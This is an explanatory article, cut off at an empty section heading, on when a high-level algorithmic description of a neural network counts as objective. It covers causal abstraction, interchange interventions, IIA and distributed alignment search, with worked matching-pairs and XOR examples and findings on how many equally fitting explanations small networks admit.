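# When a high-level description of a neural network is objective rather than an arbitrary choice

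## High-level descriptions of networks and what "objective" could mean

A high-level description of a neural network explains how the network works in fewer and coarser terms than its individual numbers. Usually it is an algorithm, a sequence of steps that the network is said to carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, produce such descriptions, and philosophers of science have long argued about similar ones for brains and organisms. Several descriptions often fit the same network equally well. The dispute is over whether one of them can be correct as a matter of fact or whether the choice is up to whoever describes the network.

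### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network passes a list of numbers, its input, through a series of layers, each a row of simple units. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by coefficients called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of the last layer are the network's output. A new input changes the activations but not the weights. In most networks, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down an algorithm for these networks, so researchers have to investigate whether a trained network runs one.

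The matching-pairs task is a small problem for trying this out. It consists of four items in two pairs, and the right answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is yes for star, star, moon, moon and for star, moon, cup, key, but no for star, star, cup, key. The task comes from psychology, where David Premack introduced a version in 1983. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, pigeons have not, and two-year-olds succeed only with explicit symbolic help. Interpretability researchers call it hierarchical equality. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each item is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network has sixteen inputs, and two items match only if all four of their numbers agree.

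Geiger, Harding and Icard also wire up a network by hand that is small enough to follow with a pencil. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output, with 36 weights between them. Let each item be 0 or 1. The first unit of the first layer computes x1 − x2 and the second computes x2 − x1, where a negative result becomes 0. Both are therefore 0 when the first two items match, and one of them is 1 when they differ. The other two units do the same for x3 and x4. Write d1 for the sum of the first two activations and d2 for the sum of the last two. The second layer holds d1 − d2 and d2 − d1 (negatives again become 0), along with d1 and d2 themselves, and the output is

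y = max(0, |d1 − d2| − 0.99 (d1 + d2)).

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. (The 0.99 needs its minus sign. With a plus, two differing pairs would give 1.98, and a wrong no.)

| Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.01 | no |
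| 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 | yes |

### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

The weights and the rule for negatives determine everything this network will ever do. The same is true of a large language model, which one could in principle write out as a single enormous formula. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, accept this but argue that such a formula would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context. They call it a "re-description fallacy" to try to settle a debate about a model's causal organisation by pointing out that it only multiplies matrices. Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point. They imagine a neuroscientist who can record and alter every neuron in a brain at will, and note that many authors have held that this scientist would still be far from understanding thought. People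 who study artificial networks can already do this to every neuron in them, limited only by available computing power.

Anyone with the full list of weights can answer any question about what the network would do by changing a number, running the network and reading off the result, but the list doesn't show which differences matter. The hand-wired network has only sixteen possible inputs, so they could all be tabulated, but a network with sixteen real-valued inputs has no finite table. The description "It checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results" covers every case in a sentence. It also extends to cases that nobody has tried, and it is worth testing because it could be wrong about them. In an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a child passes the task with shapes and faces. If she did so by that algorithm, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should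 pass with arrows too, and a failure would count against the hypothesis.

### Two algorithms for one task

At least two algorithms solve the matching-pairs task. One computes "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", then answers yes if the two values agree. Another computes only "first pair matches", then combines it with the third and fourth items to get the answer in a single step. Both give the same answer on every input, so inputs and outputs alone can't show which one the network uses. If the two-variable algorithm correctly describes the network, some part of the network carries the value of "second pair matches", and resetting that part should change the answer accordingly. The one-variable algorithm doesn't require the network to have such a part.

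Connecting either algorithm to the network requires a map, a rule that assigns a high-level value to each network state. For the hand-wired network, the map for "first pair matches" gives true if the first two activations of the first layer are equal and false otherwise. This map puts the activations 1, 0 and 0, 1 into one group, "differ", and drops the information about which item was larger. Treating a group of low-level states as one high-level state is called coarse-graining.

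An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system run. For the input 1 1 0 1, the answer is no. If we set "first pair matches" to false in the two-variable algorithm, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes yes. If we overwrite the first two activations of the network's first layer with 1 and 0, the layer becomes 1 0 0 1, the output falls to 0, and the network's answer also becomes yes. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of when such agreement holds throughout. A single agreement is weak evidence. In this case, the one-variable algorithm also outputs yes when the first pair is set to "differ" and the second pair contains 0 and 1.

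### Supervenience comes for free

High-level facts supervene on low-level facts when the high-level facts cannot differ unless the low-level facts do. Under the map above, "first pair matches" cannot change its value unless some activation changes. People sometimes mean this when they call a high-level description "grounded" in the network. Supervenience rules out descriptions that can vary independently of the network, but it doesn't rule out any coarse-graining. With inputs of 0 and 1, the hand-wired network has sixteen possible overall states, which can be sorted into groups in 10,480,142,147 ways. Every one of these groupings supervenes on the activations, because the full state of the network always determines which group it belongs to. Nearly all of them are useless, so something other than supervenience must make one description better than the rest.

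### Four standards of objectivity

On the strictest standard, exactly one description of the network is correct, regardless of its purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this view to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, describing it as a kind of scientific realism that aims at the "one true" algorithm. The usual motivation is that many algorithms would give the same answers, so behaviour alone can't show which of them the network runs, but examining its internals should. This reasoning assumes that the network runs exactly one algorithm.

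Researchers seldom argue for the assumption. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, know of no work on circuits (parts of a network that reproduce a behaviour by themselves) that states it openly. They instead find phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit". The definite article proves little, since people also say "the way to the station" even when there are several. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) more systematically compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 papers. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, and "THE circuit" was one of the recurring patterns. This was a pilot study, and they acknowledge that some of the wording may just be the field's habit.

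Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a network that solved the matching-pairs task perfectly. They found a map under which the network and the two-variable algorithm gave the same output after every intervention they tried, and concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". They also checked one alternative, that the apparent "pair matches" values were really two separate records of the individual items, and it failed. This is strong evidence that the description fits. But justifying "truly" also requires showing that every other description would fit worse, which a perfect fit for one description does not do.

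In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against the strict standard by criticising the ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase they take from a survey of the field's open problems. They point out that biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity at one level and explain it by ion channels at the next, and that neither level is more real than the other. This is an argument against a single privileged level, but not against the narrower claim that one behaviour, at one level of detail, has one correct algorithm. Méloux and colleagues test the narrower claim, so they hold both the behaviour and the style of simplification fixed when they look for conflicting explanations.

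A second standard counts as objective whatever all equally good descriptions share. Joshi and colleagues defend this standard, which they call structuralism, and cite the mathematician Henri Poincaré as a forerunner. The idea is that certain relations survive when scientists revise their view of what the world is made of. Similarly, Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry, and neither is truer than the other. If the two algorithms for matching pairs fit some network equally well, "first pair matches" is objective because both contain it, but "second pair matches" is not. This standard is fragile because each newly found description can shrink the common part, and in a bad case only the answers themselves would remain.

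By a third standard, a description is objective if it picks out a pattern that really improves prediction, which is roughly the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on an article about language models and linguistics, applies this standard to networks. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, but attributing beliefs to people still helps predict what they do. The standard is objective because whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Two quite different patterns may both improve prediction, however, so the reply says that research will probably find "shades of gray" rather than a clean verdict on which algorithms are "the real ones".

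Williams and colleagues hold the fourth position, that descriptions are only better or worse for a purpose. They want researchers to judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in the context at hand. The one-variable algorithm is enough for someone who only wants to flip the network's answer, but probably not for someone who wants to know why the network errs on the second pair.

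*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts from the same place and ends up somewhere less relaxed. It denies that a network has a single correct explanation, but argues that the matter becomes objective once the researcher has declared three things: which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest expected error,

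L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn from the declared set and D measures the gap between the two answers. Interests enter through the three choices, and which e comes out lowest is a fact about the network. Two limits remain. Several explanations can tie, in which case *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole tied class. And nothing stops a researcher from declaring a task on which a favourite explanation wins; the proposal only makes the choice visible.

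Much confusion comes from meeting one of these standards but claiming to have met another. For example, an interpretability team may find that adjusting a "deception feature" reliably changes how a model behaves. This is good evidence that the feature is useful, and perhaps that it reflects a real pattern. Joshi and colleagues observe that researchers often go on to claim that the model *has* the concept, which is a claim about what is really there. They also criticize stopping at usefulness, since success on a convenient stand-in task may not carry over to the cases that matter.

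### The tests, and how far people agree on them

Someone who has to judge a high-level description can put it through seven tests, in this order. Each has its critics.

1. State the description together with its map, and check whether interventions on both sides have matching effects. A good score for one description leaves all the others unexamined.
2. Search for other descriptions that score equally well. In a large network no search can be exhaustive.
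3. Limit the map, so that the map does not do the computing that the description credits to the network. How strict the limit should be is in dispute.
4. Sort the surviving descriptions into those that conflict and those that merely differ in detail. The two algorithms for matching pairs are a case in point.
5. Ask whether the high-level variables follow laws of their own, so that their present values suffice to predict the next ones. Many useful descriptions manage this only approximately.
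6. Ask whether the high-level variables do any causal work. Some philosophers hold that the low-level causes leave none for them to do.
7. Ask whether the description is shorter than its competitors and predicts more. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

No field has agreed on this or any other procedure. In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues proposed five principles for inferring mechanisms in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), after finding recurring bottlenecks in both neuroscience and interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says many researchers informally assume that activations encode variables, that layers combine these into circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms which people can at least partly understand. It treats formalizing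 these assumptions as future work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls proposing candidate algorithms "highly ad hoc" and tries to avoid it by asking whether two networks implement the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts must make when looking for a circuit, and concluded that circuit-level evidence does not hold up when these choices vary within a defensible range.

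## Stating the description so that it can be tested

Testing the claim "the network computes whether the first pair matches" requires specifying the algorithm's variables and the rules connecting them, a map from network states to the values of those variables, and a list pairing interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. Anyone can then change something inside the network and see whether the claim fails. Much of the theory of causal abstraction is about how to constrain the map and the list, because a loose choice of either lets nearly any claim pass.

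### Causal models

Researchers write both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so one can compute the values in order, starting with the variables that depend on no others. Run(M) is the full list of values from running model M. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms with constants. Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention on the input variables, which would otherwise stay at 0.

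The hand-wired network for matching pairs has thirteen variables, counting its inputs, hidden units and output. The two-variable algorithm has seven: the items A1 to A4, B1, B2 and the answer C. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and B2 is defined the same way for the second pair. C is 1, meaning yes, when B1 = B2.

### Exact transformation

Call the network L, for low level, and the algorithm H, for high level. The map τ takes a full state of L to a full state of H, and a second function, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

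τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and converts the final state. On the right, one converts the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) for models with random inputs, where the two sides are probability distributions. Their motivating example is total blood cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising it increased the disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a diet that adds 20 units of HDL are the same intervention on the total, but they have opposite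 effects, so no rule about the total can be right for both. Likewise, a grouping of a network's activations is wrong if two states count as the same high-level value but have different effects on the high-level result.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require that if one intervention on the network extends another, its high-level counterpart under ω extends the other's counterpart. Otherwise, two interventions that can be made in sequence on the network might correspond to contradictory settings of a single high-level variable. They offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system, all of which meet these conditions, and they write that "There is no such thing as a 'correct' model".

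### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive, because even two unrelated models can satisfy it. If the input to each model is fixed and no interventions are allowed, each model ends up in a single state. Mapping every state of one model to the state in which the other ends up then makes each model an exact transformation of the other.

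Another of their examples includes interventions, but the test still fails. In one model, X2 copies X1, and in the other the two variables are independent. Suppose the only permitted interventions are setting X1 in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value in the independent one. The results always agree, so the test doesn't detect that only the copying model has a causal link. It fails because ω is chosen separately from τ.

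Their remedy is to let the map between the models determine which interventions correspond. A low-level intervention counts as setting a high-level variable to a value only if the low-level states still possible after it map onto exactly the high-level states with that value. In their example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level variables include each group's total number of yes votes. Fixing all 33 votes in a group sets its total, but fixing a single vote as yes has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

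Beckers and Halpern expect one special case, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and each group has a map of its own. Some low-level variables may be left over. For the hand-wired network, the division looks like this:

| Algorithm | Network | Map |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | the four inputs | same value |
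| B1 | first two units of the first layer | 1 if the two are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | last two units of the first layer | 1 if the two are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | the output | 1 if the output is 0, otherwise 0 |
| nothing | the four units of the second layer | none |

### An interchange intervention by hand

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned constructive abstraction into an experimental method. The researcher states an algorithm, proposes which part of the network carries each variable, and tests this with interchange interventions. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before the third. On 1, 2, 3 it gives 6. If we replace the state of the part that supposedly holds the first sum with its state on 4, 5, 6, the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

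In the matching-pairs task, we can use 1 0 0 0 as the base input and 1 1 0 1 as the source, and transfer the value of "second pair matches" from the source to the base.

1. In the algorithm, the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so the answer is no. The source gives B2 = 0. With that value copied in, B1 and B2 are both 0 and the answer is yes.
2. In the network, the first layer is 1 0 0 0 on the base and 0 0 0 1 on the source. Copying the last two units across gives 1 0 0 1.
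3. From there the network continues as it would on the input 1 0 0 1, and the output is 0, which means yes.

The two answers agree. This case is more informative than one that changes only the first pair, because the one-variable algorithm has no "second pair matches" variable to transfer.

Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The sixteen possible inputs make 256 combinations of base and source for B1 and another 256 for B2. Whatever we swap, the number of mismatches in each pair of units, d1 or d2, stays at 0 or 1, and the output is 0 exactly when d1 = d2. The network and the algorithm therefore agree after all 512 swaps, and the IIA is 100%. An IIA figure means little without a baseline, which here is 50%, because base and source already share the value half the time and a swap that did nothing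 would be scored as correct in those cases.

Real networks rarely reach 100% on this test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried the method on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". A model built on the language model BERT judged 88% of the examples correctly, and its internals partly matched the causal structure of a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler recurrent network judged 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

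### Translation

The hand-wired network has separate units for each pair because its designers gave it separate units. Training seldom produces anything so tidy. In a trained network for the same task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found no grouping of units that worked, and had to describe the layer in different coordinates first. They explain why with a network small enough to check. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and its output should be true only if both are 1. The hidden units are

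h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2,

and the output is true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above 0. The hidden layer is simply the pair of inputs turned by 20 degrees, and the network is right on all four inputs.

Suppose we hypothesize that h1 carries the first input. On input 1 1, h1 is 0.60. If we copy that value into a run on input 0 1, where h2 is 0.94, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is false. If the hypothesis were right, the output would be true, because both inputs would count as 1. The hypothesis fails, but only because of the choice of axes. If we turn the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is exactly the first input. We change that coordinate from 0 to 1 and turn the layer forward again. Now h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 1.28, so the total is 0.08 and the output is true.

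A translation is a reversible re-description of this kind, so it loses no information. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory and identifies when operations on the translated variables behave like ordinary interventions, so that two variables can be set in either order without interfering. Geiger, Harding and Icard build on this theory to define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some admissible translation of the network.

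Much depends on which translations are admissible, because translations can do much more than rotate. Imagine a circuit that computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and separately computes D2, the final answer, directly from all four items. No part of it represents whether the second pair matches. But if we define B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 agree, the translated circuit is exactly the two-variable algorithm. To set B1 in this circuit, one has to overwrite D1 and also replace the rule for D2 so that it depends only on the third and fourth items. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count this as implementation in a minimal sense, though they acknowledge that many people would say the circuit does not really run the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if translations are unrestricted, almost any algorithm can be mapped onto almost any network.

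### Learning the map

Rotations are a modest class, but a layer with hundreds of units has far too many of them to try one by one. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a good one by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each high-level variable may occupy. Each training step then goes as follows:

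1. Run the network on a base input and on one or more source inputs.
2. Rotate the layer's activations in each run.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base run with those from the source runs.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding intervention, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

Training changes only the map and leaves the network's weights fixed. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, which is to score the trained rotation on interventions held out from training. It chooses the number of coordinates by training separately with different numbers and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids that search with Boundless DAS, a version of the method that learns the number along with the rotation. *Addressing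 divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which the map can be any learned invertible function and some coordinates represent activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

The method fits a map to the researcher's hypothesis, and even a perfect fit can mislead about what the coordinates encode. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a language model that compared sentences differing in a single word. They hypothesized a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and the search reached 100% IIA. But further analysis showed that the coordinates broke down into a record of each word. Swapping both records at once has the same effect as swapping the entailment relation, so IIA alone can't distinguish the two cases. The same check on matching pairs found no such breakdown, so their claim about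 that network is stronger.

### Why a good description may be slightly wrong

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason why a description with 100% IIA may not be the best one. On many accounts, part of a network represents something only if it could also misrepresent it, and a description that fits perfectly does not allow for misrepresentation.

Suppose the last unit in the first layer of the hand-wired network, which responds when the second pair is 0 1, breaks and always holds 0. The network now treats 0 1 as a match. It gives the wrong answer on four of the sixteen inputs, and the IIA of the two-variable algorithm drops to 75%. We can restore a perfect fit by replacing B2 with a new variable, "the second pair matches or is 0 1". But under that description the network makes no errors, because it computes the new variable correctly. To count its treatment of 0 1 as an error, we need to keep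 the original description, even though it fits less well.

There are other reasons to tolerate some misfit. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one. Simpler algorithms may also predict new cases better. However, tolerance can excuse any failure, since a researcher can blame every counterexample on the network rather than the description. Independent evidence that the network made an error helps to prevent this. If the larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, the simpler description captures what the network is moving towards. Without such evidence, a low IIA is better read as a sign that the description is wrong.

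### How the test can mislead

The most common shortcut is to label part of a network without testing a map. In the second layer of the hand-wired network, the third unit is 1 whenever the first pair differs and 0 whenever it matches, so a probe, which is a small model trained to read a variable off the activations, would score 100% on it. The label "first pair differs" correctly describes this correlation, but the unit alone cannot serve as the algorithm's variable. For example, the base 1 1 0 0 has the second layer 0 0 0 0, and the source 1 0 0 0 has the second layer 1 0 1 0. If we copy only the third unit from source to base, the layer becomes 0 0 1 0 and the output stays at 0, meaning yes, whereas the algorithm answers no when its variable is changed in the same way. Over all combinations of base and source, swapping this unit gives an IIA of 62.5%, not much above the 50% for swapping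 nothing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which a probe finds information that has no causal role in the network.

No input ever produces the layer 0 0 1 0, so a defender of the label could reply that the network's response to it doesn't matter. Testing unreachable states can also count unfairly against a good description. Under the map for B1, equal activations mean "match". If we overwrite the first two units of the first layer with 1 and 1 while the second pair matches, the output is 0.02, meaning no, although the algorithm's answer is yes. But x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive, so the network never enters that state. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow the map to leave some states without a value, so that this one need not count against the description. Interchange interventions also help because they copy values from real runs, but they can still combine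 those values in ways that no input would. Whether a description should hold in unreachable states depends on what it is for. Anyone who plans to edit the network, and not just to predict its ordinary behaviour, has reason to care about them.

Narrow test inputs cause the opposite problem by making a description fit too well. If the second pair matches in every test input, the description "answer yes if the first pair matches" is always right, even though it is wrong on all eight inputs where the second pair differs. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that this danger grows as tools for finding maps become more powerful, because they can overfit to the inputs used in the search. Holding back some inputs for a final check helps only if they include kinds of input that the search didn't cover.

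### How well the measures catch bad descriptions

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures of how well a high-level description fits a system. They used ten simulated systems, each with an agreed high-level description, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, the MOS 6502 processor and a small transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers. They wrote the maps linking each system to its description by hand, then made invalid versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions under which the description holds. On a scale from 0 for no error to 1 for the maximum error, a measure had to be at most 0.10 for a valid description and at least 0.15 for an invalid one.

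Measures based on causal abstraction separated the two best. Prediction error, similarity of internal representations and compression were useful as diagnostics, but none could reliably establish that a description was valid. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It applies matching interventions to both levels, converts the network's result with the map, and averages the difference between that and the description's result. Unlike IIA, it requires a map that gives actual values, and it can check variables in the middle of the computation as well as the output. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the description treats as irrelevant, to test whether they are.

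Six purpose-built traps show where the measures differ. In each, the description is wrong in a way that ordinary observation would miss.

| What is wrong | IIA | CAE without disturbing omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable affects the outcome | missed | missed | caught |
| A hidden backup path leads to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong value | missed | caught | caught |
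| A supposed intermediate step has no effect | caught | caught | caught |
| The rule is wrong only for unreachable states | caught | caught | caught |
| A real intermediate step is described as having no effect | missed | caught | caught |

Suppose a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. An invalid description of it has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, which gives the same z for every x. If we copy the value of m from a run on x = 3 into a run on x = 1, separately in the system and in the description, both output 9, so IIA doesn't detect the error. If we instead set m to 6 in both, the system outputs 9 and the description outputs 7. However, the description would be exactly right under a map that multiplies the system's m by 1.5. IIA misses the fault because it doesn't require us to specify which number each state stands for.

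The last row is more puzzling. Swapping the intermediate value should change the system's output but not the description's, so IIA should detect the mismatch. The way the study implemented IIA may explain why it didn't.

For most systems, 30 interventions were enough for the CAE to distinguish valid descriptions from invalid ones almost every time, though the gas needed more. Rare errors took more interventions to find. In the number-ranking transformer, the invalid description failed only when the first number was the smallest, and detecting this 95% of the time took about 2.5 interventions per number in the list, or roughly 25 for a list of ten. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network. Finding no error in 30 interventions is therefore good evidence against an error that affects a fifth of cases, but almost no evidence against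 one that affects a thousandth.

These results favour the CAE, but the team that proposed it also designed the traps. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are open to debate and suggest adding systems from other groups and possibly blind evaluations. There is also less evidence for the check on omitted parts than the table suggests, because only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, had any omitted parts to disturb. In the others, every variable was either in the map or declared internal, meaning that it only passes mapped values along. The second layer of the hand-wired network would need the same declaration, since disturbing it changes the output even though the description is correct. The CAE takes the description and its map as given, so it can't rule out a map made complicated enough to pass.

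## Searching for other descriptions that fit equally well

The two-variable algorithm passes every swap on the hand-wired network, but so does another algorithm. This one sets E1 to true when only the first pair differs and E2 to true when only the second pair differs, and answers no if either is true. The first and fourth units of the network's second layer encode E1, and the other two encode E2. On the input 1 0 0 1 both pairs differ, so the second layer is 0 0 1 1 and the answer is yes. If we copy in the values of the first and fourth units from a run on 1 0 0 0, where only the first pair differs, the layer becomes 1 0 1 0 and the output rises to 0.01, meaning no. The algorithm also answers no when E1 is changed to true. The network and this algorithm agree after all 512 swaps, while swaps that did nothing would give 68.75% agreement.

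Both descriptions can be correct because they concern different layers. The network first checks each pair and then looks for a lone mismatch. In other cases, two descriptions cannot both be correct, and researchers can find such conflicts only by searching for competing descriptions.

### Four ways to have several answers

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely, given the modelling assumptions. In the model y = abx, measurements of x and y determine the product ab but not a and b separately, so a = 2, b = 3 fits exactly as well as a = 1, b = 6. More data won't settle the values, but a further assumption, such as a = 1, would. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of networks, which are non-identifiable when the accepted tests do not single out one description. Two explanations of the same behaviour, in the same style of simplification,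 conflict if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The alternatives researchers find depend on where they start. Some first find a circuit and then interpret its parts. They may find several circuits that reproduce the behaviour, or several interpretations of the same circuit. Others start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the activations, as in distributed alignment search. They may find that several algorithms fit, or that the same algorithm fits in several locations.

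### Complete searches in small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check for all four. The task was XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They searched it as follows:

1. For circuits, they listed every sub-network, deleted the rest of the network and ran what was left. A circuit counted as perfect if it made no errors.
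2. For readings, they went through each perfect circuit layer by layer and looked for logic gates such as AND and OR. A unit counted as a gate if a single cut-off divided its activations in the way the gate's output would. They ignored readings that merely swapped the labels 0 and 1.
3. For algorithms and locations, they took two formulas for XOR and tried every group of units as the place for each intermediate value. A mapping counted as perfect if its IIA was 100%, and they kept only the minimal ones.

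| What could vary | What stayed fixed | Found in this network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | the behaviour | 85 perfect circuits |
| Reading | one circuit | 535.8 on average |
| Algorithm | the behaviour | both of the two tried |
| Location | one algorithm | 159 perfect minimal mappings, for the two algorithms together |

That makes 45,543 readings from the first approach and 159 mappings from the second, most of them incompatible with one another.

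They then repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These totals are high partly because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit, and bigger networks have more connections to add. But the totals also leave out some descriptions, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network and readings that spread one gate over several units. It is more telling that none of the networks of different sizes had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

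Pushing the training error very low modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but did not remove the problem. Several descriptions also fitted untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Training one network on several gates in parallel helped more. The number of descriptions fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease, since a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each.

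They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It takes 784 pixel values and passes them through two layers of 128 units each, then three layers of three units each, and finally an output. The small final part, from the three-unit layers onward, contains 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these can be attached to the complete first part, so the whole network has at least that many.

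### Two readings of one circuit

In a second XOR network, the search found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings between them. One of these circuits has two units in each hidden layer and 24 readings. Here are two of them:

| Unit | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | above −0.003 means "at most one input is 1" | above 0.321 means "neither input is 1" |
| First layer, unit 2 | above 0.693 means "neither input is 1" | above 0.230 means "at most one input is 1" |
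| Second layer, unit 1 | above 0.151 means "the inputs are equal" | above 0.397 means "both inputs are 1" |
| Second layer, unit 2 | above 0.777 means "at most one input is 1" | above 0.987 means "exactly one input is 1" |
| Output | the opposite of unit 1 | the same as unit 2 |

On the input 0 1, the first layer holds true and false under reading A. Unit 1 of the second layer computes "if the first, then the second", which is false, and the output reverses it to give 1. Unit 2 computes "the first or the second", which is true, but the output does not depend on it. Under reading B, the first layer holds false and true. Unit 1 of the second layer computes "neither of them", which is false. Unit 2 computes "the second but not the first", which is true, and the output copies it to give 1. Both readings also give the right answer on the other three inputs. They interpret every hidden unit differently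 and differ on which unit determines the output.

Both descriptions fit because the activations have more than two levels. Unit 1 of the first layer has its lowest activation on input 1 1, a higher one on 0 1 and 1 0, and its highest on 0 0. A yes-or-no label needs a single cut-off, which can go below or above the middle level.

Interventions might settle some of these disagreements. For example, one of the other readings is the same as A except that the output computes "unit 2 but not unit 1". The two readings differ only when both units are false, and no input produces that state. One would have to force the units into it to tell the readings apart, and the search for readings didn't do this.

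The search for algorithms used interventions and still left several candidates. Four of the 56 formulas for XOR fitted this network perfectly, in twelve placements. Two of the four differ only in whether they label a value or its opposite as true, so they hardly count as different descriptions. But candidates can also differ in location, which relabelling can't remove. The value "at least one input is 1" fits equally well in the first or the third unit of the first layer. Choosing the smallest description doesn't always single one out either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two smallest explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

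### Features that change with the random seed

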